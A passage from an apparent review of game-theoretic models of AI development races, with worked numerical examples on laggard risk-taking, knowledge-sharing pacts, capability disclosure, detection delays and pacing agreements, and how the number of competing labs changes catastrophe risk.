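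Reducing the winner's advantage, W, makes pausing easier at every gap. Since W multiplies the right-hand side of both conditions, cutting it from 1 to 0.7 multiplies every boundary value of 1 + C by 0.7. At parity, both states then pause for certain once C is above 5.9, down from 8.9. At a gap of 0.2, this threshold falls from 3.6 to 2.2. The gap at which the coordination problem disappears does not change, because W scales both boundaries by the same factor.

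More uncertainty also favours pausing at parity. When σ doubles to 0.2, the value of C above which both states are sure to pause falls from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In their formulas, though, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so σ measures only luck about who wins. Because one state wins even when both pause, a "pause" is closer to slow and completely safe development than to a permanent halt.

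The 15 percent figure is also weak. It comes from surveys in which AI researchers estimated the overall risk of catastrophe, but the model should use the additional risk that a state creates by racing instead of pausing. The model also applies the same 15 percent to both states, although the laggard may understand its technology less well than the leader does.

### When catching up makes a laggard safer

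That last assumption matters because a laggard that catches up may also learn how to avoid a disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to minimise its dangers. If the states are highly hostile to each other and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners while it is behind to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

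A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. As in the 2013 model, a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − e, and a disaster 0. The laggard has a crude version of the technology that it barely understands. If it waits, the leader will finish safely, and the laggard gets 1 − e. If it deploys the crude version now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise the attempt fails harmlessly and the leader goes on to win. Gambling pays if

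w + (1 − w − d)(1 − e) > 1 − e,

which simplifies to

e > d/(w + d).

The laggard gambles when enmity is above 0.25 if gambling gives it a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, gambling is worth 0.6 to the laggard and waiting is worth 0.5. The shared risk of disaster is then 10 percent, all of it from the laggard's gamble.

If the laggard catches up, both states understand the technology better and can deploy an equally effective version that causes a disaster only 1 percent of the time. Each wins about half the time, so neither has to take a large risk to remain competitive. A state could still choose a more powerful version with a 10 percent risk, but that would be worthwhile only if it raised the state's chance of winning from 49.5 percent to more than 58.5 percent. Otherwise, both states choose the safer version, and the shared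 risk falls from 10 percent to 1 percent.

The usual result, that a closer race is more dangerous, holds again when either hostility or the laggard's capability is low. At an enmity of 0.2, the laggard in the example no longer gambles, because defeat is tolerable and avoiding it does not justify a 10 percent chance of disaster. The laggard also waits at an enmity of 0.5 if the crude version has only a 5 percent chance of winning, since gambling is then worthwhile only above an enmity of 0.67. In both cases the leader finishes safely. If the laggard then catches up and both states deploy the version with a 1 percent risk, the shared risk rises from zero to 1 percent.

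Stafford, Trager and Dafoe describe the same reversal. With moderate enmity or a weak laggard, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. The disagreement with Roussel and colleagues therefore depends on what the laggard gains by catching up. If it gains capability but rushing remains just as dangerous, a closer race gives both sides more reason to hurry. If it also learns how to use the technology safely, it can stop taking the gamble and still compete.

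A leader that expects the laggard to take risks may also hurry, because a disaster caused by the laggard would hurt the leader too, and finishing first would remove the laggard's reason to try. A laggard close enough to catch up can therefore add more danger than its own chance of causing a disaster.

Safety research can also backfire in this setting. Stafford and his co-authors find that when states hold back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can prompt the states to use them, which offsets some or all of the improvement. Economists call this *risk compensation*. In the example, a laggard with an enmity of 0.2 does not use the crude version when its risk is 10 percent. If research lowers that risk to 7 percent, gambling becomes just worthwhile, and the shared risk rises from zero to 7 percent. If research lowers it to 1 percent, the laggard still gambles, but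 the shared risk is only 1 percent.

### When a laggard gives up

The laggards in these models pay nothing to stay in the race. Real developers have to pay for chips and staff whether they win or not, and economists who studied patent races in the 1980s found that such costs can lead a firm that is far behind to drop out.

In the simplest case, even a tiny head start is enough to decide the race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) model two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with the time they have spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to support one firm but not two. If one firm starts a day before the other, it stays a day ahead for as long as both continue, so it will be the first with enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival.

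From then on the leader has no reason to quit, while the follower still expects to lose money and would have to leave. The follower can foresee this, and any money it spent before that point would be wasted, so it drops out at the start. It does so even if its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's. Fudenberg and colleagues call this *ε-preemption*, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

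The result changes if the follower can jump ahead. This may happen when research has several stages and the follower can finish an early stage first, or when firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. In these versions, firms may compete hard while they are nearly even, and the others drop out of the race once one firm is far enough ahead.

Later work found a similar pattern in firms' effort. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same in a two-stage race. In an earlier model, from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

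These models measure effort, so they do not directly show how much risk a developer would take. A developer that is behind may well spend less than the leader while taking fewer precautions, because it loses its research spending whether or not it wins but may suffer from its own haste only if it wins.

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) presents a single model in which the laggard may gamble or give up. Two contestants pay a running cost to stay in and can leave at any time. Each chooses between steady progress and a risky move that can carry it forward or set it back. Whoever is ahead may succeed at any moment and take the whole prize.

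The follower in this model takes the risky move as long as it is still competing, no matter how poor the move's average result. It needs a large change in position because steady progress only preserves the gap. Once the leader is far enough ahead, even the risky move gives the follower too small a chance of catching up to justify the running cost, so it drops out.

The leader usually prefers steady progress if the risky move is no better on average. If the risky move is somewhat better, the leader takes it when it is so far ahead that the follower is close to quitting. A lucky result would then drive the follower out for good, and a bad one would not put the leader in much danger.

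The larger the prize relative to the running cost, the further the follower falls behind before it leaves. If the prize is too small, even the leader stops because it cannot cover its costs. A fall in the prize can therefore remove a risk-taking follower from the race, which cannot happen in the 2013 model.

In Liu's model, "risk" means uncertainty about a contestant's own progress, and a failed gamble harms nobody else. The model therefore supports a claim about when laggards gamble, but not about how dangerous their gambles are. Combined with Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's result, it suggests that the most dangerous laggard is too far behind to win by ordinary means but close enough to win by gambling.

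### Trading knowledge for restraint

A laggard close behind the leader is dangerous, but it also has something to bargain with. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not diverting it to weapons. Grossman and Shapiro had already examined a commercial form of sharing, in which the leader licenses its results to the follower.

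No court or government enforces the pact. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can resume racing, and vice versa. Each side therefore has to prefer the pact to an open race, and the capability gap affects the two sides in opposite ways.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 100 more to either side than losing it, and that the laggard would win an open race with probability q. The laggard gains on balance from its own research however far behind it is, so it won't give up. If the leader shares, it loses 20 in advantage but reduces its expected damage from the laggard's accidents by 5, a net loss of 15. Sharing also removes the leader's chance of losing the race, a benefit worth 100q, so the leader agrees only if q is above 15 percent.

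The laggard gives up its chance of winning, which is also worth 100q. Suppose the discoveries it receives in exchange are worth 30 more to it than what its own research would bring in along the way. It then agrees only if q is below 30 percent. A pact is therefore possible when the laggard's chance of winning is between 15 and 30 percent. In a logistic contest with σ at 0.1, that corresponds to a capability gap between about 0.09 and 0.17. With a smaller gap the laggard would rather race, and with a larger one the leader would rather keep its discoveries.

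This matches Stafford and Trager's result that when rewards are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. High rewards can also make a pact possible. If winning in the example were worth only 20 more than losing, the laggard would accept the discoveries at any gap. But with so little to protect, the leader would agree only if the laggard had a better than 75 percent chance of winning, which no laggard has.

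A pact in which the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race can be less stable than one in which the leader shares its discoveries. While the payments continue, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the offer and race while it still can. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise.

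A pact also needs some way to detect cheating, since the laggard could do research in secret and the leader could hold back discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that sharing can still work when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. For example, a laggard that does secret research spends money on it and risks losing the shared discoveries if the leader finds out, so the research may not be worthwhile even when the laggard has a fair chance of hiding it.

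## What changes when rivals can see each other's progress

A developer responds to the capability gap it thinks exists, which may differ from the actual gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the United States favoured speed over safety in the race for the atomic bomb partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

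Such mistakes can raise the risk of disaster in the contest with luck from the previous section. With an enmity of 1, a σ of 0.1 and an actual gap of 0.5, the risk is 58 percent if both developers know the gap. If both believe the gap is only 0.2, the leader lowers its safety level from 0.49 to 0.29 to protect a lead that was never in much danger, and the risk rises to 71 percent.

Overestimating the gap is also dangerous. If the actual gap is 0.2 and both believe it is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.49 when it should have chosen 0.29. It then wins only 16 percent of the time, usually losing to a laggard whose level is 0.13. The risk is 82 percent, compared with 76 percent if both had known the actual gap.

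### Learning where a rival stands

Disclosure doesn't necessarily lower risk, because developers without information also differ from developers with wrong information. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which two states know both capabilities with those in which each knows only its own. They keep most of the 2013 model but decide the winner by the same contest with luck, and measure its decisiveness by m, which equals 1/σ. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 60 percent of the time when m is 2, and 88 percent when m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when the new technology is a further version of an existing one.

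In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, making capabilities public has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply because a small advantage could decide the race. The researchers find that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, luck matters more, so a small cut in safety improves a state's odds less and close rivals have less reason to make one.

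A simplified example with invented numbers shows the ranking change. Each of two developers is equally likely to be weak (capability 0) or strong (capability 0.5). Enmity is 1, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

| | Decisiveness of 10 | Decisiveness of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Private information: strong developer's safety | 0.44 | 1 |
| Private information: weak developer's safety | 0.18 | 0.88 |
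| Public information: safety of two equal developers | 0.20 | 1 |
| Public information: leader's safety | 0.49 | 1 |
| Public information: laggard's safety | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Total risk with private information | 64% | 5.1% |
| Total risk with public information | 69% | 3.9% |

In the decisive race, most of the harm from disclosure occurs when both developers are strong. Each would choose a safety level of 0.44 without knowing how strong the other is, but chooses 0.20 once both know they are evenly matched. A leader that learns of its lead becomes only slightly more careful.

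In the less decisive race, equally capable developers take full precautions if they know they are equal. A weak developer that doesn't know its rival's capability cuts its safety to 0.88 in case the rival is strong. Disclosure prevents this cut when both are weak, which outweighs the extra risk the laggard takes when their capabilities differ. The ranking changes in the direction that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, but the benefit here comes from rivals learning that they are equal rather than that they are far apart.

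These results differ from the 2013 results because the rival with the higher score is no longer certain to win, so rivals that know they are evenly matched keep some of their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, and find that the race is then more dangerous regardless of what the states know.

### When to stop if a rival is watching

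These states choose their precautions once, so they can use information about their rivals only to judge how close the race is. If developers can react during the race, they can also see whether a rival is holding back and make their own restraint depend on it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed. Each continues until it stops, and it cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

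Suppose that another month of development would raise all of a firm's later profits by 3 percent and carries a 2 percent chance of losing them. The firm should continue if its rival's technology stays where it is. If the chance of disaster were 4 percent, it should stop. In general, a firm in this position continues while

proportional gain in profit > hazard.

Both sides are rates, so doubling every profit would not change the decision.

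The proportional gain from advancing depends on how advanced the rival is, so Fudenberg and Koh give a lower and an upper limit on how far the technology goes. A firm would stop at the lower limit if its rival had never left the starting point, and at the upper limit if its rival had just stopped at the same level. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces this proportional gain, so the upper limit is at least as high as the lower one.

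In one example, customers divide their spending between the two firms according to the firms' technologies. Advancing raises the value of a firm's own market by 30 percent per unit of time. If the firm is level with its rival, advancing also adds 50 percent by winning customers, for a total of 80 percent. The hazard starts at 20 percent per unit of time and grows exponentially at a rate of 40 percent.

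- If the firms could commit to stopping together, neither would gain customers from the other, so they would stop when the hazard reached 30 percent. This happens at time 1.0, with a 22 percent chance of disaster by then.
- The lower limit on the technology is at time 1.9, when the chance of disaster has reached 44 percent.
- The upper limit is at time 3.5, when the hazard equals the full 80 percent gain. The chance of disaster by then is 78 percent.

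Competition pushes both firms well past time 1.0, the stopping point they would choose together, even though each sees immediately when the other stops. They can't agree to stop then because a firm whose rival has stopped for good would rather continue alone and take the rival's customers.

At the upper limit this temptation disappears. If one firm stops, the other sees it and prefers to stop too, so neither needs to fear the other pulling ahead. In every equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the upper limit or stop at different times before it. For the values in this example, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an equilibrium in which the firms stop together.

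### Slow detection and distrust

Suppose now that there is a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and remains exposed to disaster. If the delay is long enough, stopping alone is never worthwhile, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster is certain, although there are also equilibria in which they stop.

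In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, even very slow detection can discourage endless racing. The hazard is constant, and the expected time until a disaster is one unit. If both firms stop, each receives a total value of 10 times its current profit per unit of time, compared with about 1.2 times if they race forever. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 units on average to notice that its rival has stopped. With a delay that long, a firm that stops has only a 6 percent chance of being noticed before a disaster, but this is enough to make stopping about as good as racing because a joint stop is worth so much more.

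With shorter delays, each firm would like the other to stop first, since the second to stop ends up slightly ahead. This can push the technology past the upper limit, but only a little if detection is fast, because the second firm's advantage shrinks as the delay shortens, while each extra moment of racing still lowers both firms' payoffs by about as much as before. Under some further conditions, Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

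Distrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that the rival is a type that never stops, whatever it sees. If each firm thinks this is very likely, it expects its rival to keep racing even if it stops, so both race to disaster in every equilibrium, even if both were willing to stop. With more trust, they may be able to stop together at an agreed time, although racing remains an equilibrium. With still more trust, a firm can risk stopping first, and the chance that two willing firms never stop shrinks as trust grows.

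Faster detection can make matters worse in the middle of this range. Suppose, in the same numerical case, that each firm believes there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can stop together at an agreed time if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 units. If the delay is between 0.6 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.6, a firm is willing to stop first.

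Detection speeds in the middle range are dangerous because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. A firm loses less by waiting when it can learn sooner that its rival has stopped, so faster detection makes a simultaneous stop break down. With even faster detection, the firm that stops first is exposed so briefly that it no longer needs the other to stop at the same time. But in this example, no detection speed is enough if the chance that the rival will stop is below about 5 percent.

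The results also depend on the assumption that the danger ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variant in which a finished system remains dangerous. In that variant, a firm that stops avoids only the increase in the hazard that further development would cause. If further development would not increase the hazard, even a severe hazard gives the firm no reason to stop.

### A leader that pauses for safety research

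Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes this continuing danger and also lets firms pause and resume. The state of safety research sets a threshold that rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm can develop. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is positive even if both firms have paused, and it may grow with that firm's distance from the threshold.

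The firms can restrain themselves by following what Fudenberg and Koh call the *pacing profile*. The follower develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pause until either the threshold or the follower catches up. Once both firms are at the threshold, they advance only as fast as safety research does.

Restraint by the leader involves a follower that keeps racing. The follower adds no danger while it is behind, because the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm. By catching up quickly, it also shortens the leader's wait, and the leader would be less willing to pause for a slower follower. The leader gives up its lead in return for a safer future, but it won't do so if safety research is too far behind, because the wait would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to disaster for too long.

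Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of hazard. The case where the hazard is constant above the threshold shows where the boundaries come from. A firm's profit grows at a rate α from its own full-speed development and shrinks at a rate β from its rival's. If both firms slow to speed g, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows, it gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still reduces its profit at the full rate β.

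With g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the two thresholds for the hazard are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is worth more than pacing even when both firms would pace, so pacing cannot last. If it is above 1, racing together is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing. Between 0.5 and 1, each firm will match its rival, whether the rival paces or races. Faster safety research reduces what a firm gives up by pacing, and a g of 0.75 would halve both thresholds.

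With a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit for two firms level with the threshold, and racing together is worth 0.34. A firm can't get the 0.40 by slowing down if its rival is committed to racing. This resembles the game with careful and hasty developers in which both outcomes were equilibria, except that the firms here can see each other's choices and respond.

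### Models that rivals can't see yet

Those responses may come too late if a firm can hide its progress. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm deploys its model after a fixed lag L, and that the model becomes visible to the rival, earns money and creates danger only once it is deployed. Both firms begin by pacing, and each threatens to race if it discovers that the other has raced.

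If rivals agree to develop at pace g, where full speed is 1, a firm that secretly develops at full speed gains a capability lead of 1 − g for every unit of time before its rival finds out. If the rival finds out only when the cheater's first model appears, after a lag of L, the cheater is ahead by L(1 − g) and keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing at once. The longer the lag, the less the rival's threat to race deters cheating.

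In the example with a hazard of 0.9, pacing can last only if the lag is at most 0.61 units of time, long enough for a cheater to gain a lead of about 0.30. With a hazard of 0.6, the longest possible lag is only 0.09, because racing is less dangerous and so more tempting. Pacing can last with any lag if the hazard is at least 1, but it can't last even with immediate visibility if the hazard is below 0.5.

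The assumption that a hidden model creates no danger is questionable. Fudenberg and Koh themselves cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. A hidden model could also speed up development of the next one, which would make cheating more rewarding than in this calculation.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers might shorten the lag by having an outside evaluator, such as METR, follow their internal research. The rival then wouldn't have to wait for a deployment to find out that a developer had stopped pacing. This works only if the evaluator reports its findings to the rival soon enough and the developer can't also hide a project from the evaluator.

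### What published weights reveal

An open release gives rivals some of this information. Anyone can run the model and measure what it does, what it costs to run and how much further training improves it. Rivals could already learn some of this if the developer sold access to the model. The weights don't show what the laggard is training next or anything about the leader's unreleased models.

In an invented example, the leader sells a model that scores 58 and has an internal one that scores 64. The laggard has published the weights of a model that scores 55 and has an internal one that scores 60. The actual gap between their best models is 4 points. If the leader compares its internal model with the laggard's published one, it may conclude that it is 9 points ahead. If the laggard compares its internal model with the one the leader sells, it may conclude that it is 2 points ahead. An outsider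 who compares the two public models finds a gap of 3 points, which is close to the actual gap only by chance.

The leader knows from the laggard's release that the laggard has reached 55, so its own lead is at most 9 points, which may be smaller than it had thought. The models give different results on whether this knowledge lowers the risk, because the effect depends on how decisive the race is and on what each developer believed before. The laggard learns nothing new about the leader from its own release.

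Published weights are also poor evidence of restraint. Anyone could test Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published it, but no one could tell from those tests how quickly Moonshot was developing K3.1 Pro. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a laggard has a short lag if it publishes each model soon after training it. This doesn't change the leader's lag, and pacing also requires the laggard to detect a leader that secretly races.

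## How the number of contenders changes risk-taking

Most of the races discussed so far have had two contenders. Openly releasing an AI model can add more, because developers that couldn't have trained a competitive model from scratch can build on the released one. In the 2013 race model, adding a team usually makes the race more dangerous, since each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking more risk. Later race models include two other reasons why an extra team can increase the danger.

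One reason more contenders can mean more risk-taking is that each bears a smaller share of the hazard it adds. Suppose equally hasty developers together create a 20 percent chance of a disaster that would ruin them all. A developer that becomes careful removes about half of that danger if there are two developers, but only about a tenth if there are ten, even though it gives up just as much speed. With ten, nine tenths of the benefit also goes to its rivals.

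Adding developers also gives each one more rivals to take the prize from. If two equal developers compete for a prize of 100, each can expect 50 and could gain at most another 50 by pulling ahead. With ten developers, each can expect 10 and could gain up to 90.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a disaster. If the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives.

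A small example with invented numbers behaves in the same way. The firms split 12 units of resources equally. A firm's chance of reaching AGI per unit of time equals the amount it spends on speed, and the chance that its AGI causes a disaster equals the share of its resources spent on speed. If the winner's AGI causes a disaster, every firm loses 1. Otherwise, the winner gains 1. The firms discount future payoffs at a rate of 1 per unit of time.

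| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 6 | 28% | −0.12 |

Once the number of firms in this example exceeds three, each firm would be better off if nobody ever built AGI, yet all of them continue. If one of six firms dropped out while the others carried on as before, its expected payoff would fall from −0.12 to −0.21, because it could no longer win but would still suffer from a rival's disaster.

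Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find a critical number of firms in their model. Below it, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, and above it they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three work, suggests that this may explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. They may also want regulation because a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up.

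In the race to deploy AGI in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe does not affect when the players deploy. If winning is worth 10 and the expected damage from a disaster is 50 whoever wins, a player gets −40 by winning and −50 by losing. Raising the damage to 500 leaves the difference at 10. The damage cancels out only if a disaster is just as likely after a rival's deployment as after the player's own. In the fixed-pool example, a firm can make its own AGI safer, so a larger loss from disaster would still make it more careful.

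### Why more resources per firm can raise or lower risk

In Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also lowers the chance of disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raises it when there are more.

The small example shows one way this can happen. Call the share spent on speed φ and each firm's expected payoff from the race U. If a firm spends slightly more on speed, three things change:

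- It is more likely to win soon, and a win is worth 1 − 2φ on average, since it brings a gain of 1 with probability 1 − φ and a loss of 1 with probability φ.
- Its own wins become riskier, which costs it 2φ.
- The race ends sooner, so it gives up U, the payoff it was expecting from letting the race run.

At equilibrium these balance, so 1 − 4φ = U. A firm that expects a higher payoff from the race therefore spends a smaller share on speed.

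Extra resources end the race sooner, so the firms discount its outcome less. With two firms the outcome is a gain on average, so less discounting makes U larger and φ falls. With six firms it is a loss on average, so U becomes more negative and φ rises. If each firm's resources grow from 1 unit to 10, the chance of disaster falls from 23.9 to 21.4 percent with two firms and rises from 27.4 to 29.1 percent with six. With three firms U is zero, so timing doesn't matter and the chance stays at 25 percent.

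A limit on computing power could backfire in an industry with few developers, because they might cut safety as well as speed. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety.

Assuming a fixed pool of computing power suits a period when chipmakers cannot expand supply quickly, so a new developer takes computing power from existing ones. If the new developer brings additional chips into the race, the pool grows with the number of contenders, which requires a different model.

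### The hurdle for a month's delay

In Gan's model, each of N labs has computing power that doesn't depend on how many other labs there are, and chooses what share of it to spend on capability research. One lab wins a prize Π. Every lab, including the winner, keeps a value B as long as no lab causes a disaster. The labs discount future payoffs at a rate r per month.

The contest sensitivity κ measures how much an earlier arrival helps. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ). When κ is 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5, and a lab with that lead over two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if no lab had a lead.

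A lab that slows down arrives later but has more time for safety research. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the total hazard over the whole period of development. Gan assumes that each of the N labs accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard. If one lab delays by a month, the cumulative hazard falls by V/N, and that lab's expected payoff rises by the same proportion.

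The delay costs the lab r through discounting. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning. When all labs are level, each wins with probability 1/N, and the logistic contest gives a fall of

κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) = κ(N − 1)/N².

The lab loses that fraction of Π from an expected total of Π/N + B, so its proportional loss is

[κ(N − 1)Π/N²] / [Π/N + B] = κ(N − 1)Π/[N(Π + NB)].

It accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying everything by N gives the hurdle:

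V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

Both parts grow as more labs join. The first grows because each lab removes a smaller share of the total hazard by waiting. The second grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from, although the fraction Π/(Π + NB) shrinks as each new lab adds its own value B.

If a common rule made all the labs wait together, no lab's chance of winning would change, and the whole reduction in hazard would count. The labs would then jointly accept any month with V ≥ r, regardless of their number.

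### Two, three and four labs

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and Π at three times B. With a hurdle of 5 percent a month, a lab delays another month only if doing so cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.05.

| Labs | First part, Nr | Second part, from the contest | Hurdle per month | Share of computing power for research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
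| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

With four labs, the labs put all their computing power into research except the 5 percent that Gan reserves for safety, leaving none for customers. A fifth lab raises the hurdle again but changes nothing else, because the labs have no more computing power to move into research.

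The research shares differ far more than the finishing dates. A lab that halves its share from 50 to 25 percent finishes only about four months later, partly because its stock of chips keeps growing, so it has more of them for the later stages. A modest change in how long the labs are willing to wait therefore requires a large change in their research shares.

These figures are assumed inputs and their consequences, not estimates. The row for three labs mostly repeats Gan's assumptions, so only the change from that row to the others is a result of the model. That change would also differ if labs treated arriving first as less important. Halving κ with three labs gives a research share of 8 percent and a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly below the result for two labs at the original κ.

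Gan also removes the two reasons for haste one at a time in the three-lab case. The chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent if arriving early did not help a lab win the prize, and 33 percent if it did help but each lab counted the hazard from its own research in full. A common rule would lower the chance to 6 percent. Neither reason alone brings the chance close to 75 percent. The two reasons multiply each other because a lab that counts only a third of its hazard gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including better odds of winning.

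The relative importance of the two factors depends on how dangerous the technology is. Gan removes them in both orders, averages the results, and attributes 65 percent of the extra risk from racing to the contest. That share is only 44 percent in a scenario where development at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

### When each lab adds its own danger

In the table above, a fourth lab adds chips to the race but does not by itself add danger, because Gan divides the industry's hazard by the number of labs. Four labs at a given research share are together exactly as dangerous as three. This isolates the change in incentives, but it is an odd way to model another developer starting to train powerful models.

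Gan's alternative is to fix the hazard of each lab at a third of what three labs produce together. A lab's delay then removes the same amount of danger however many rivals it has, and the hurdle becomes

V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB).

With the same inputs, this gives 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three labs, each has less reason to hurry, and its research share can fall, because a small head start is less likely to decide the outcome for any one lab. Each lab's responsibility for the danger no longer shrinks to offset this effect.

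The total risk still rises, because a fourth lab increases the danger at any given speed by a third, while the small drop in the hurdle slows each lab only a little. In the calibrated cases, Gan finds that total risk rises with each added lab, from one up to five. He does not claim that this holds in general, and it could fail if an extra lab slowed the others much more sharply than it does here.

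### When two contenders are the worst number

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyses a race in which adding contenders beyond two reduces the danger. Each contender decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but loosening them past an unknown threshold causes a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the contender with the loosest restrictions, so a new contender that chooses the same restrictions as the others adds no danger.

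Polborn's historical example is the fear during the Second World War that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Under the laws of physics, an American bomb and a German one carried the same risk, and a third country with an equally powerful bomb would not have increased it. Gan's fixed hazard per lab fits a different kind of danger, in which each lab might separately lose control of its own system.

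In both models, though, a contender that goes slightly further than the rest bears its own loss in full, no matter how many rivals would die with it. The shrinking share of responsibility, which did the most to raise Gan's first set of hurdles, is therefore absent.

What remains is the contest, and here the two models have the same form. If Π is again the prize and B is what a contender loses in a disaster even when it would not have won, the incentive to hurry changes with N in proportion to

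(N − 1)/[N(Π + NB)].

A third contender raises this only if Π is larger than B, and a fourth only if Π is more than five times B. Gan sets the prize at three times B, so three labs is the worst number. Polborn assumes the prize is no larger than B, so two is the worst. He considers this assumption mild because someone with a larger Π would prefer an even chance of victory or catastrophe to surviving without the prize. The assumption seems mild if the catastrophe is human extinction and the contenders care about it as people. But a company that counts only its profits could easily have a Π above B.

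In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises linearly as restrictions loosen. If the prize is a tenth of B, and a technology 10 percent stronger than a rival's has about 1.33 times the odds of winning, two contenders accept a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, three accept 6.1 percent, and five accept 4.5 percent. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions, because a contender that is more careful than its rivals weakens itself without making anyone safer.

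These figures assume that all the contenders value the prize equally. In Polborn's model, the contender who values it most sets the pace, because the others would fall behind and gain nothing by holding back. Adding a third contender who values the prize twice as much as the first two raises the chance of catastrophe from 6.7 to 11 percent, whereas adding one who values it the same as they do lowers the chance to 6.1 percent.

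More competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience, so fewer firms deploy than would maximise their joint profits. The same model can produce a race to the bottom when moving first brings an advantage, which is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

### Whether rivals follow a lab that slows down

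The number of contenders also affects what one careful developer can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, rivals in Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to safer, slower development. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect, in which case adding that contender would lower the risk.

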